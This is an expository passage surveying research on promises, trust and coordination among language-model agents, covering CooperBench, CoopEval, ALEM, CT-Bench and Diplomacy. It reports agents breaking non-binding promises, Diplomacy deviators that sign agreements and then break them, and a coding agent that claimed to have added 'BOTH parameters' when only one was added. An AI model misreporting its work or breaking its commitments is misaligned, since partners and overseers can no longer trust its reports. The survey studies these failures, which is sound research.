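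Llama's choices also don't follow the announcements as this reading predicts. The other agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish, so when they broke an announcement, they had nearly always promised the cheap one. When Llama spoke first, the Claude agents promised the cheap dish about 14% of the time and the GPT agents about 79%, yet Llama ordered it more often among the Claude agents. When Llama spoke last, the GPT agents again promised the cheap dish far more often, but Llama ordered it about equally often in both groups.

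Some weaker evidence supports the convention. When Llama spoke first, its order matched the others' announcements in 55% of comparisons among Claude agents and 52% among GPT agents, compared with about 49% and 39% expected if its orders were unrelated to the announcements. But the match rates could also be this high if promises of the cheap dish and Llama's orders of it both became rarer over time.

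A general tendency to cooperate explains more. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though they told one another they would order the expensive one. Llama 3, an older model in the family, seems to have a similar tendency. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), an earlier study by Fontana and colleagues found that it was markedly more cooperative than people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But a fixed tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Llama agents ordered the cheap dish much less often when grouped with Claude and GPT agents. They may have cooperated less when others kept ordering the expensive dish.

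Llama may also reason less well about payoffs. It might work out that everyone does better if all order the cheap meal, but not that it would earn more by ordering the expensive one, whatever the others order. Its tendency to stay home in El Farol fits this explanation, but its results in the fishing game don't. Llama groups earned 2.05 per agent per round in that game, compared with 1.12 for GPT and 1.15 for Claude.

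An experiment could separate these explanations by seating one Llama agent with four scripted diners whose previous orders are the same in every condition. The researcher would vary the diners' announcements, whether the prompt lists the payoff from each dish, and whether it states that announcements are non-binding.

| Explanation | Others announce cheap instead of expensive | Prompt shows the payoffs | Prompt states that announcements don't bind |
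|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements count as commitments | Llama orders cheap more often | Little change | Llama follows announcements less |
| General tendency to cooperate | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Weak reasoning about payoffs | Little change | Llama orders expensive more often | Little change |

The evidence so far favours a tendency to cooperate over a different convention about announcements, though not decisively, and more than one explanation may be right. Further runs that vary the diners' previous orders would show whether Llama responds to what others do rather than what they say.

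### Whether agents learn from a partner's record

Calibration requires an agent to notice which peers are reliable and act accordingly. Current models are better at noticing than at acting on what they notice. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers from past interactions more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Reliability in these tests meant giving correct answers rather than keeping promises.

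*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested both steps in repeated negotiations. Five agents voted on projects, and a deal needed four votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each game, the other agents updated their private trust scores, the only information they carried into the next game.

One of the updating methods was an adapted beta reputation system, an older rule for estimating reliability from good and bad experiences. In its simplest form, after $k$ kept promises and $b$ broken ones, the estimate is

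$$\hat{q} = \frac{k+1}{k+b+2}.$$

A listener first puts the chance that a stranger will keep its promise at one half. In the Stag Hunt, one broken promise lowers this estimate to one third and a second lowers it to one quarter, at which point the listener should stop acting on the stranger's promises. The version in the experiment also gave older evidence less weight, so an agent could recover from a bad start.

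By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments in the main set-up, but showing them the scores did not significantly increase agreement. In groups with only one hard bargainer, Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games without scores and in 35.5% to 45.0% with them. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores, the deal rate rose to 68.5% with the best two methods. It was 55.5% when the prompt included an explanation but the scores were random, so the agents needed both useful scores and instructions to get the full benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less, though it identified the saboteur more accurately with the best method.

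Distrust also led agents to make the mistake of rejecting offers that were better for them than no deal, and they did this often. A promise is worth less if the speaker is unreliable, but the terms of a deal in this game did not depend on who proposed it. Rejecting an offer could make sense as a way to hold out for more, but it often contributed to the failure to reach a deal. In many failed games, an honest agent cast the deciding vote by joining the saboteur against an acceptable proposal.

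*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) compared seven models' decisions with the mathematically best ones. The 324 scenarios involved simulated partners that could fail, and specified the rules and costs exactly. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate work, check it or take it over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, GPT-6 Luna in 74.7%, and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%.

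Most of the weaker models also responded to evidence, but often bought too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract after a partner had succeeded and a contract with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the incentives after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. They changed their decision in the right direction but were too cautious both times, which a test of responsiveness alone would not have shown.

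Trust games provide less evidence about learning. In the standard version, one player sends some money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites experiments by Xie and colleagues in which models playing human characters were generally willing to send money. Sending money to a stranger shows some initial trust, but the sender has no record to learn from. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tests learning better because it uses several rounds against partners that follow fixed patterns.

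### A default of trust or a default of doubt

When a partner has no record, the listener has to start from an assumption. The case for trusting is strongest when a broken promise would do the listener little harm. In the Stag Hunt, a listener that considers a stranger equally likely to keep or break its word should follow the promise, because a probability of one half is above the one-third threshold. Trust can also produce better evidence, since an agent learns how well its partner works only if it lets the partner do some of the work. When players gain by matching each other's actions, doubt can be self-fulfilling, because a speaker that expects not to be believed has less reason to keep its word.

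Doubt is most justified when one failure can wipe out the benefit of many successes, as with the deleted files. A listener that always trusts by default is also easy to exploit, since an agent that never expects to meet it again loses nothing by lying. A listener also can't assume that agents usually keep their word at first. Even in Weakest Link, where an agent can benefit from keeping a promise of high effort, GPT-5.2 kept only 43% of its first-round announcements and Llama 28%, while Claude agents kept all of theirs.

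*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) argues that people working with language models should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. The same seems right for agents working with one another. A listener can start with the speaker's incentives to estimate how likely a promise is to be kept, and use the stakes to decide how likely that must be before it acts on the promise. It can then revise its estimate as it sees which promises the speaker keeps.

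Checking the promise can be better than either default if the check uses few enough points. Suppose a listener in the Stag Hunt can give up some points to see the speaker's action before choosing its own. Before subtracting those points, it would get 5 if the speaker plays A and 1 otherwise, or $1 + 4q$ on average. This is $1 - q$ more than it would get by acting on its best guess when $q$ is above one third, and $2q$ more when $q$ is below. The gain is largest, about 0.67 points, when $q$ is one third. For a speaker that keeps 95% of its promises, the gain is only 0.05 points.

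## Commitments between agents that share a task

Agents that work in parallel often can't check a promise before relying on it, because the promised work doesn't exist yet. Suppose agent A will write a function that loads a file, and agent B will write the code that calls it. If A tells B the function's name and inputs, B can start without waiting for A to finish, but B's code will fail if A delivers a function with a different name or inputs.

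Neither agent gains by breaking such a promise, since both succeed if the combined program works and both fail if it doesn't. The promise is therefore self-committing and self-signalling, like the promise to be at the station. But a plan that depends on many promises is fragile even when both agents are fairly reliable. If B relies on ten promises and A has a 95% chance of keeping each, independently of the others, A keeps all ten only about 60% of the time.

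### Two features in one program

CooperBench, the set of programming tasks described at the start, tests how well agents manage this. Khatua and colleagues wrote pools of small features, averaging 52 changed lines each, for 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Every pair of features from the same pool is a task, with one feature for each agent. Every pool has a joint solution that passes all its tests, so the two features can always coexist. But in 77.3% of tasks, simply combining the reference solutions for the two features produces a conflict.

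The agents work on separate copies of the program and don't see the tests. They may divide the work differently from how they received it. When they finish, software first tries an ordinary merge of their edits. If the result fails the tests, the software tries again, keeping both agents' versions of any conflicting lines. If that also fails, a small language model resolves the conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

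For comparison, a single agent received both features. The table gives success rates calculated from the published counts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

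Every model did worse in pairs, although each agent in a pair had half the work. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare attention for coordination on easy tasks but lose that capacity as the programming gets harder. On the hardest tasks, a single agent mostly fails too, so the gap can't be large. These rates don't count any time a pair saves by working in parallel.

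In the version of their paper presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks in which each agent could complete its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks as pairs, so lack of programming skill can't fully explain the failures. Pairs of human developers given tasks under the same constraints solved about 9 in 10, compared with 3 in 10 for the agents, so splitting the work doesn't by itself make the tasks this hard.

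On 46 tasks that were easier than average, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because each extra feature can also fail. If features failed independently and all had to work, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The measured rates are well below that, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another.

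### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without the messaging tool. The table shows the share of tasks that passed all tests, first without messages and then with them. (For GPT-5 and Claude, the final rates differ by one task from those above.)

| Model | After an ordinary merge | After all three merge attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% → 20.4% | 27.9% → 27.9% |
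| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% → 16.7% | 27.3% → 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% → 7.4% | 14.9% → 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 6.9% → 6.8% | 14.7% → 13.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.5% → 2.3% | 3.4% → 4.6% |

The final column supports the paper's conclusion that communication didn't improve success, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. The middle column is more encouraging for the two strongest models, whose messages helped them avoid editing the same lines. However, software that keeps both versions of conflicting lines fixed most of the same problems without any messages. In a project with only an ordinary merge, communication would have raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 percentage points.

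Early, specific messages were associated with fewer merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts also had more mentions of line numbers (32.6 compared with 22.5) and fewer questions per plan. These are correlations, and agents may find it easier to plan early on simple tasks, but early planning was associated with significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels.

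Agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function, which groups items such as users by city. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and it was supposed to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit which part. The first agent mentioned the correct default, but the second later reported that the option was on by default, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

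The prompt may have contributed to this. It told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, share exact line ranges and coordinate "line-by-line", but it didn't tell them to agree on default values or on how their features should interact. It also required a final status message, which probably accounts for some of the repetition that Khatua and colleagues criticise. They had repeatedly revised the prompt in response to failures, but this brought only small improvements. A useful comparison would be a prompt that also asked the agents to agree on how their code should behave.

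### Three causes of failure

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent acted as though work that its partner had clearly described would not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never made an agreement that either could check | 32% |
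| Communication | The agents failed to exchange the information or decisions they needed | 26% |

Expectation failures often lead to duplicated work. In one run, an agent was adding a type of identifier called a guid and warned its partner that adding the same code "WILL create a merge conflict". Despite this warning, the partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the guid type. The merged program kept the partner's version, which lacked the curly braces that the tests required. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) uses this exchange to show that fluent language can hide a failure to coordinate.

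In one commitment failure, an agent promised to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to the part of a program that creates an object. It later reported that it had added "BOTH parameters", but the merged program contained only `fallback_processor` and crashed when the tests supplied `max_batch_size`.

In the communication example, which is the simplest, one agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. Both agents continued working on assumptions that might have been incompatible.

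An expectation failure is a lack of responsiveness by the listener, and a commitment failure is usually a broken promise by the speaker. Neither is likely to be deceit, because two agents that share a task gain nothing by deceiving each other. The agent with the missing setting may have forgotten half of its promise, or written the report from its plan rather than its code.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training contributes to expectation failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But an agent with a separate copy of the program has to trust what its partner says. This hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't test it. It can't explain the commitment failures, where more suspicion might have helped the partner.

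Some pairs coordinated well without being told how, though this was rare. They explicitly confirmed who would do what, divided a file into exact ranges of lines, or had one agent set out two complete plans and let the other choose. These approaches left much less to interpretation than a general offer to avoid conflicts.

### How far to trust the labels

The 32% for commitment failures is a share of failed runs, not the rate at which agents break promises. It leaves out every promise that agents kept and every broken promise that did no harm. With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 46%. The interval for expectation failures is about 29% to 56%, so the sample is too small to establish which of the two is more common.

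Deciding on a cause also takes judgement. If a promised change is missing from the merged program, the agent may never have made the change, or its partner's edits may have overwritten it. In one run, an agent added functions to a file while its partner rewrote the surrounding code. The merge produced no conflicts, but the functions disappeared. The agent had kept its promise, but would seem to have broken it if a labeller saw only the merged program. A labeller has to look at each agent's own edits to tell these cases apart.

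Khatua and colleagues had a language model label only the more visible symptoms, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question. GPT-5 labelled all the failed runs using the messages, each agent's edits and the test results. It was allowed to report a coordination failure only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of one. Its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 randomly sampled runs (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%).

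That is good agreement for the labels as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the rare ones, because the 50 runs covered ten symptoms. It also doesn't validate the causes, which people assigned by hand. The boundaries between causes seem unclear. The conference version combines broken commitments and incorrect expectations into one category, and adds a new one for trouble with version-control tools, which programmers use to combine their changes. The broad finding has better support. Khatua and colleagues note that Cemri and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis of why multi-agent systems fail, also found misalignment between agents to be a major category.

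### Meeting at the right place and time

In programming tasks, agents can't see their partners' work. Other experiments put agents in a shared world, where they can see some of what the others do but have to time their actions. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested 13 models in ALEM, a survival game in which teams explore, mine, build and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts mining and another has to finish within a short window, so the first agent's effort is wasted if the second doesn't finish in time.

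At every step, each agent can message the team and update a private notepad. The researchers scored ordinary progress and coordinated tasks separately, each as a percentage of the maximum possible reward. The table shows the two scores in that order, for teams whose agents all ran on the same model.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1%, 18.0% | 15.1%, 23.4% | 13.8%, 17.5% |
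| GPT-5.4 | 14.1%, 7.0% | 10.0%, 4.0% | 11.8%, 4.2% |

On the hard setting, the GPT-5.4 teams were nearly as good as the Gemini teams at ordinary tasks but earned only a quarter as much from coordinated ones. The much smaller Gemma 4 26B also coordinated better than GPT-5.4 on this setting. GPT-5.4 agents traded resources more often than any other model's agents, so they weren't simply uncooperative. An agent can decide on its own to give a teammate wood, but completing a handover requires two agents to act on the same plan.

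All the scores are low, and much better play is possible. Three of the researchers played one session on the hard setting and earned 22.1% of the total reward within 455 of the 10,000 available steps, while Gemini earned 15.4% over full episodes. However, one session by the game's designers is only a rough guide to human performance.

Tessera and colleagues found that communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did, which seems to contradict CooperBench. The findings may differ because the agents had to agree on different things. In ALEM, agents mostly use messages to settle who will be where and when, and the game displays cues showing what each joint task requires. Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8% on coordinated tasks when given these cues and the coordination rules, but 0.7% when given only the basic rules of the game. Programming agents also used messages well to agree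 on locations, but they failed more often to agree on what the code should do, which a display could not have shown them.

Teams that mixed models made more ordinary progress than single-model teams but earned less from coordinated tasks. Agents running on the same model may predict one another more easily, though differences in how the models phrase or read messages could also explain the lower earnings.

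### When talking costs time

The drawback of communication was clearer in *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026). Teams of three or six agents collected resources in a similar game, where valuable resources required tools, prerequisites and several agents in the same place. Each agent committed to a plan before the team acted. Some teams sent no messages, some had a leader, and in others the agents discussed their plans in a fixed order. Every team had a limit on real time as well as on game steps, so talking or waiting used up time the team could have spent acting.

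| Team | No messages | Leader | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| Six GPT-5.4 agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| Three GPT-5.4-mini agents | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| Six GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Three Llama 4 Scout agents | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Six Llama 4 Scout agents | 33 | 51 | 20 |

(The figures are average scores over five runs and vary widely. The standard deviation for the best team was 406.)

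Messages did help the GPT-5.4 agents plan for the tools and prerequisites they needed. In the teams of three, the measure of missing tools and prerequisites, which is 0 when agents have everything they need, fell from 0.24 without messages to 0.11 with a leader and 0.07 with a fixed order. But the number of game steps they completed also fell, from about 100 without messages to 68 with a leader and 54 with a fixed order. Losing the last steps does particular harm to the results because the most valuable resources become available late in the game. A longer time limit might therefore reverse the ranking.

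Leaders also sometimes created commitments that nobody could keep. GPT-5.4-mini leaders assigned tasks for which the workers lacked the tools, and the workers followed the assignments anyway. This resembles the empty promises described earlier, except that the leader made the mistake first, rather than the agent doing the work. GPT-5.4 leaders assigned such tasks less often.

Even the strongest model, GPT-5.4, still had trouble being in the right place. In teams of three, its shortfall on this requirement was between 0.36 and 0.43, whether or not the agents talked. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of coordination is largely separate from understanding what a task requires.

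### Whether more capable models will fix this

The models in the original CooperBench experiment date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. One could argue that these failures will disappear without any special effort:

1. Agents fail together because they lack ability, not because the situation makes success impossible.
2. The missing ability improves as models get better at working alone.
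3. It improves fast enough to close the gap between one agent and two.

The human pairs solved about 9 in 10 tasks under the same constraints, which supports the claim that success is possible. But the model's ability isn't the only thing that can be changed. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising teams of agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three arrangements on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent working alone solved 26, two agents in the standard set-up solved 13, and two agents using Relic solved 28. So the model evidently had enough skill to coordinate with the right support. The sample is small and the results come from the system's own developers, but the difference between 13 and 28 is large.

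Individual skill helps agents coordinate, but it's a poor guide to which model will coordinate best. Stronger models usually have higher success rates in pairs, and GPT-5.4 leaders made fewer impossible assignments than GPT-5.4-mini leaders. But MiniMax-M2 was much better than Qwen3-Coder at working alone and hardly better in pairs. GPT-5.4, a newer model, also showed a gap between individual skill and coordination in ALEM. In the revenue experiment described earlier, o3 cooperated less well than the weaker o3-mini.

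The evidence is weakest for the claim that the gap between pairs and single agents will close by itself. In the original experiment, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents solved 55% as many tasks as one agent did. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents, a model released in February 2026, solved 50% as many. These results show no sign of the gap closing between the two models, but they don't prove that nothing changed, because the tests used different sets of tasks and 47 tasks are too few to detect a modest improvement. If pairs keep failing half the tasks in which each agent can do its own part, then even pairs of perfect programmers would succeed only about half the time.

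*Relic* reports higher success rates on the full benchmark, with 59.1% for the best earlier system with two equal agents, 74.4% for the best with a leader, and 79.1% for its own. These rates aren't comparable with those of January 2026 because they cover only the 469 tasks that remained after the researchers excluded those they judged to be broken. The system that scored 59.1% also let agents use a shared repository. According to CooperBench's documentation, this lets an agent fetch its partner's code and merge it before the end, which removes part of the original difficulty. Better models, better tools and an easier set of tasks could all have contributed to the higher scores.

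Tests from the second half of 2026 still find similar failures. *WideSWE* (2026) contains 120 tasks that require linked changes in several separate programs. The best of seven set-ups completed 42.5% of them, and agents sometimes left work unfinished that they had recognised as necessary. In *SWE-Touch*, a user edited the code while an agent was working on it, which lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points. The agents could inspect the new code, but they sometimes kept conflicting code or replaced it without checking properly. Giving an agent access to its partner's work therefore won't help unless the agent also inspects that work and changes its plan.

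No published comparison of single agents and pairs appears to cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench team expects the problem to be solvable through training that rewards coordination, rather than through better prompts. This optimism is reasonable because the Gemini teams' scores in ALEM show that a general-purpose model can coordinate about as well as it does ordinary tasks. The scores don't show that the next model will do so without such training. The *Relic* results suggest that changing how agents work together can help in the meantime.

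## Making commitments binding

A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't credible, because a player who breaks it gets 3 points instead of 2. Enforcement can make it credible, either by lowering the payoff from breaking it or by preventing the player from breaking it. The listener then has to trust the enforcer instead of the speaker.

### A payment from the lone defector

Under the simplest contract, a player who defects while the other cooperates pays the cooperator an amount $t$. One player's payoffs are then:

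| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $2$ | $t$ |
| Defect | $3 - t$ | $1$ |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when $2 > 3 - t$. If the other player defects, it is better when $t > 1$. Both conditions hold when $t > 1$, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. With a payment of 1.5, for example, cooperating yields 2 instead of 1.5 if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Neither player pays anything if both cooperate.

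Tewolde and colleagues use a version for any number of players, in which everyone who cooperates collects $M$ from each of the others. These payments cancel out if everyone cooperates. In the five-player Diner's Dilemma, a diner who cooperates by ordering the cheap dish collects $4M$, and the amount it owes the others doesn't depend on its own order. The expensive dish is worth 3.8 points more, so the cheap one becomes dominant once $M$ exceeds 0.95.

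The contract takes effect only if all the players accept it. This matters because payments that each player commits to separately don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005. Even when a good contract is on offer, everyone rejecting it and defecting remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by accepting alone.

### A mediator that acts for both players

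A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Each player may delegate its choice to the mediator or choose for itself. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
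| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both delegate, each gets 2. A player who switches to defecting directly gets only 1, because the mediator then defects for the other player. Joint delegation is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Delegating also never yields less than defecting directly. If the mediator instead always cooperated for its clients, a client facing a defector would get 0.

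### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that players can also commit without a mediator if each submits a program to play for them. Each program can read the others' text before choosing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text matches its own exactly and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

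The same idea works for many other outcomes and games. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1.

The proof assumes that the players use an agreed programming language, that every program finishes, and that the text each program reads is the text the computer runs. It also requires the programs' texts to match exactly, so adding a blank line to one turns cooperation into defection. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run the other program instead of comparing texts.

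*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple program of this kind. It cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move. The outright cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. A program that always defects gets $1 + 2\varepsilon$ on average against it, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* deals with slow programs differently, by lowering a player's payoff the longer its program runs.

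*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) generalises the result from programs to commitment devices of any kind. Each of two players may decline to commit or pick a device whose action depends on the other player's choice. The players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what they could secure for themselves. The theorem assumes that the devices are available and do exactly what they specify.

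Language models fit these assumptions poorly. Reading a model's billions of parameters doesn't tell another agent what the model will do, and the same prompt can produce different actions. An agent could instead write and submit a short program, but Tewolde and colleagues left this option for future work and tested four others.

### Four arrangements compared

The CoopEval benchmark covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense, which pushes both towards 2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

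The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, under four kinds of arrangement:

- **Repetition.** The same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
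- **Reputation.** Agents meet new partners every round and see their recent records. In a fuller version, they also see the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Each agent proposes a mediator, the agents vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts.** The agents propose and vote on payments in the same way, and the winning contract applies if all of them accept it.

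In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages come from the paper, and the scores for single games are calculated from its payoffs.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
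| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

All of these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, though the reputation variants need suitable conditions on what the records show. The two with outside enforcement, contracts and mediation, did best in practice. Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, and with three players, one such agent is enough to stop the mediator from cooperating for everyone.

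The agents didn't need to be generous for these arrangements to work. When GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, the most common reasons for cooperating were the agent's own payoff and equilibrium play. Stated reasons can be a poor guide to what caused a choice, but these at least match the instructions.

### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Repetition works because the agent harmed by a defection can punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 point now. If the partner responds by defecting for the next three rounds, the expected loss is $0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 \approx 1.95$ points, which is more than the gain.

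When agents change partners, strangers have to punish defectors, and they first have to judge the record correctly. Suppose B exploits A, and A defects when it meets B again. C then meets A and sees that A defected in its last round. Unless C knows what B did, it mistakes A for an exploiter and defects as well, and that defection goes on C's record.

The models' behaviour made such chains likely. In the first round, before any agent had a record, every model except the two Gemini versions defected or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

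Fuller records should help C tell punishment from exploitation, but they lowered the scores, possibly because the models handled long histories badly. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing fewer past rounds tended to improve cooperation under reputation. A lower chance of another round also tended to improve it, although theory predicts the opposite because players have less future cooperation to lose. This suggests that the models weren't making the calculation about future losses that is supposed to sustain cooperation among strangers.

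### What selection for payoff did

If people switch to whichever model earns most, exploitative models might spread. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this, starting with equal shares of the six models. At each step, a model's share $x_i$ grew or shrank according to its average payoff $f_i$ against the current mix:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{x_i e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

After 1,000 steps without any arrangement, the average score had fallen from 0.07 to 0.02, because the more cooperative models had died out. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts it reached 1.00. (The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.)

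Exploitation stops producing high payoffs once its victims are gone. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest. This is encouraging, but the simulation only reweights six fixed models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a new model specifically to exploit the survivors.

### Diplomacy players that punish broken agreements

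Selection can also gradually eliminate enforcement if punishing others hurts the punisher. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* Diplomacy, using agents that predate today's language-model agents. These agents chose moves with trained neural networks and exchanged formal contracts about the next turn instead of free text. Some contracts were promises of peace between two players, and others fixed the exact moves of both.

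When the software made agreements binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. The researchers then removed the enforcement and added deviators, agents that could agree to a contract and break it on the next turn. Even simple deviators won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

The honest agents did better once they retaliated against peers that broke agreements. When most players retaliated, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their agreements. A deviator that optimised its behaviour against such a group learned to break agreements only very rarely.

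In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, one agent that broke its agreements kept a slight advantage even when others retaliated, and the agents that retaliated lost points by doing so. An agent could therefore do better by leaving the punishment to others, and the group of punishers wasn't completely stable when agents could learn. Outside enforcement avoids this problem because players don't have to give up points to punish each other, although somebody still has to pay for the enforcer.

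### A board game with promises and contracts

CoopEval's contracts had to cover only a handful of possible outcomes. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can negotiate contracts in a longer game, CT-Bench.

Two agents, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the goal in the opposite corner. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red has 14 red chips and Blue has 14 blue ones, plus two green chips each for the goal square, so neither has the chips to enter squares of the other's colour. An agent gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

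The agents can make non-binding promises to supply the chips for a certain number of each other's moves. When the partner reaches a square that it lacks the chip for, the harness prompts the agent that made the promise to decide whether to hand one over. Refusing saves that agent 5 points, and if it has received all the help it needs, it has no further reason to agree.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards, with instructions to be selfish. On average, they broke 32% of these promises, including cases where the agent had run out of chips. The next table compares each model's break rate with how often both agents reached the goal without a contract and with a binding contract for specific squares.

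| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finished, no contract | Both finished, binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

The contract greatly helped the three models that had finished least often and did almost nothing for the others. It didn't make the agents more honest. With the contract, they made 38% fewer non-binding promises but broke a similar share of them (29%).

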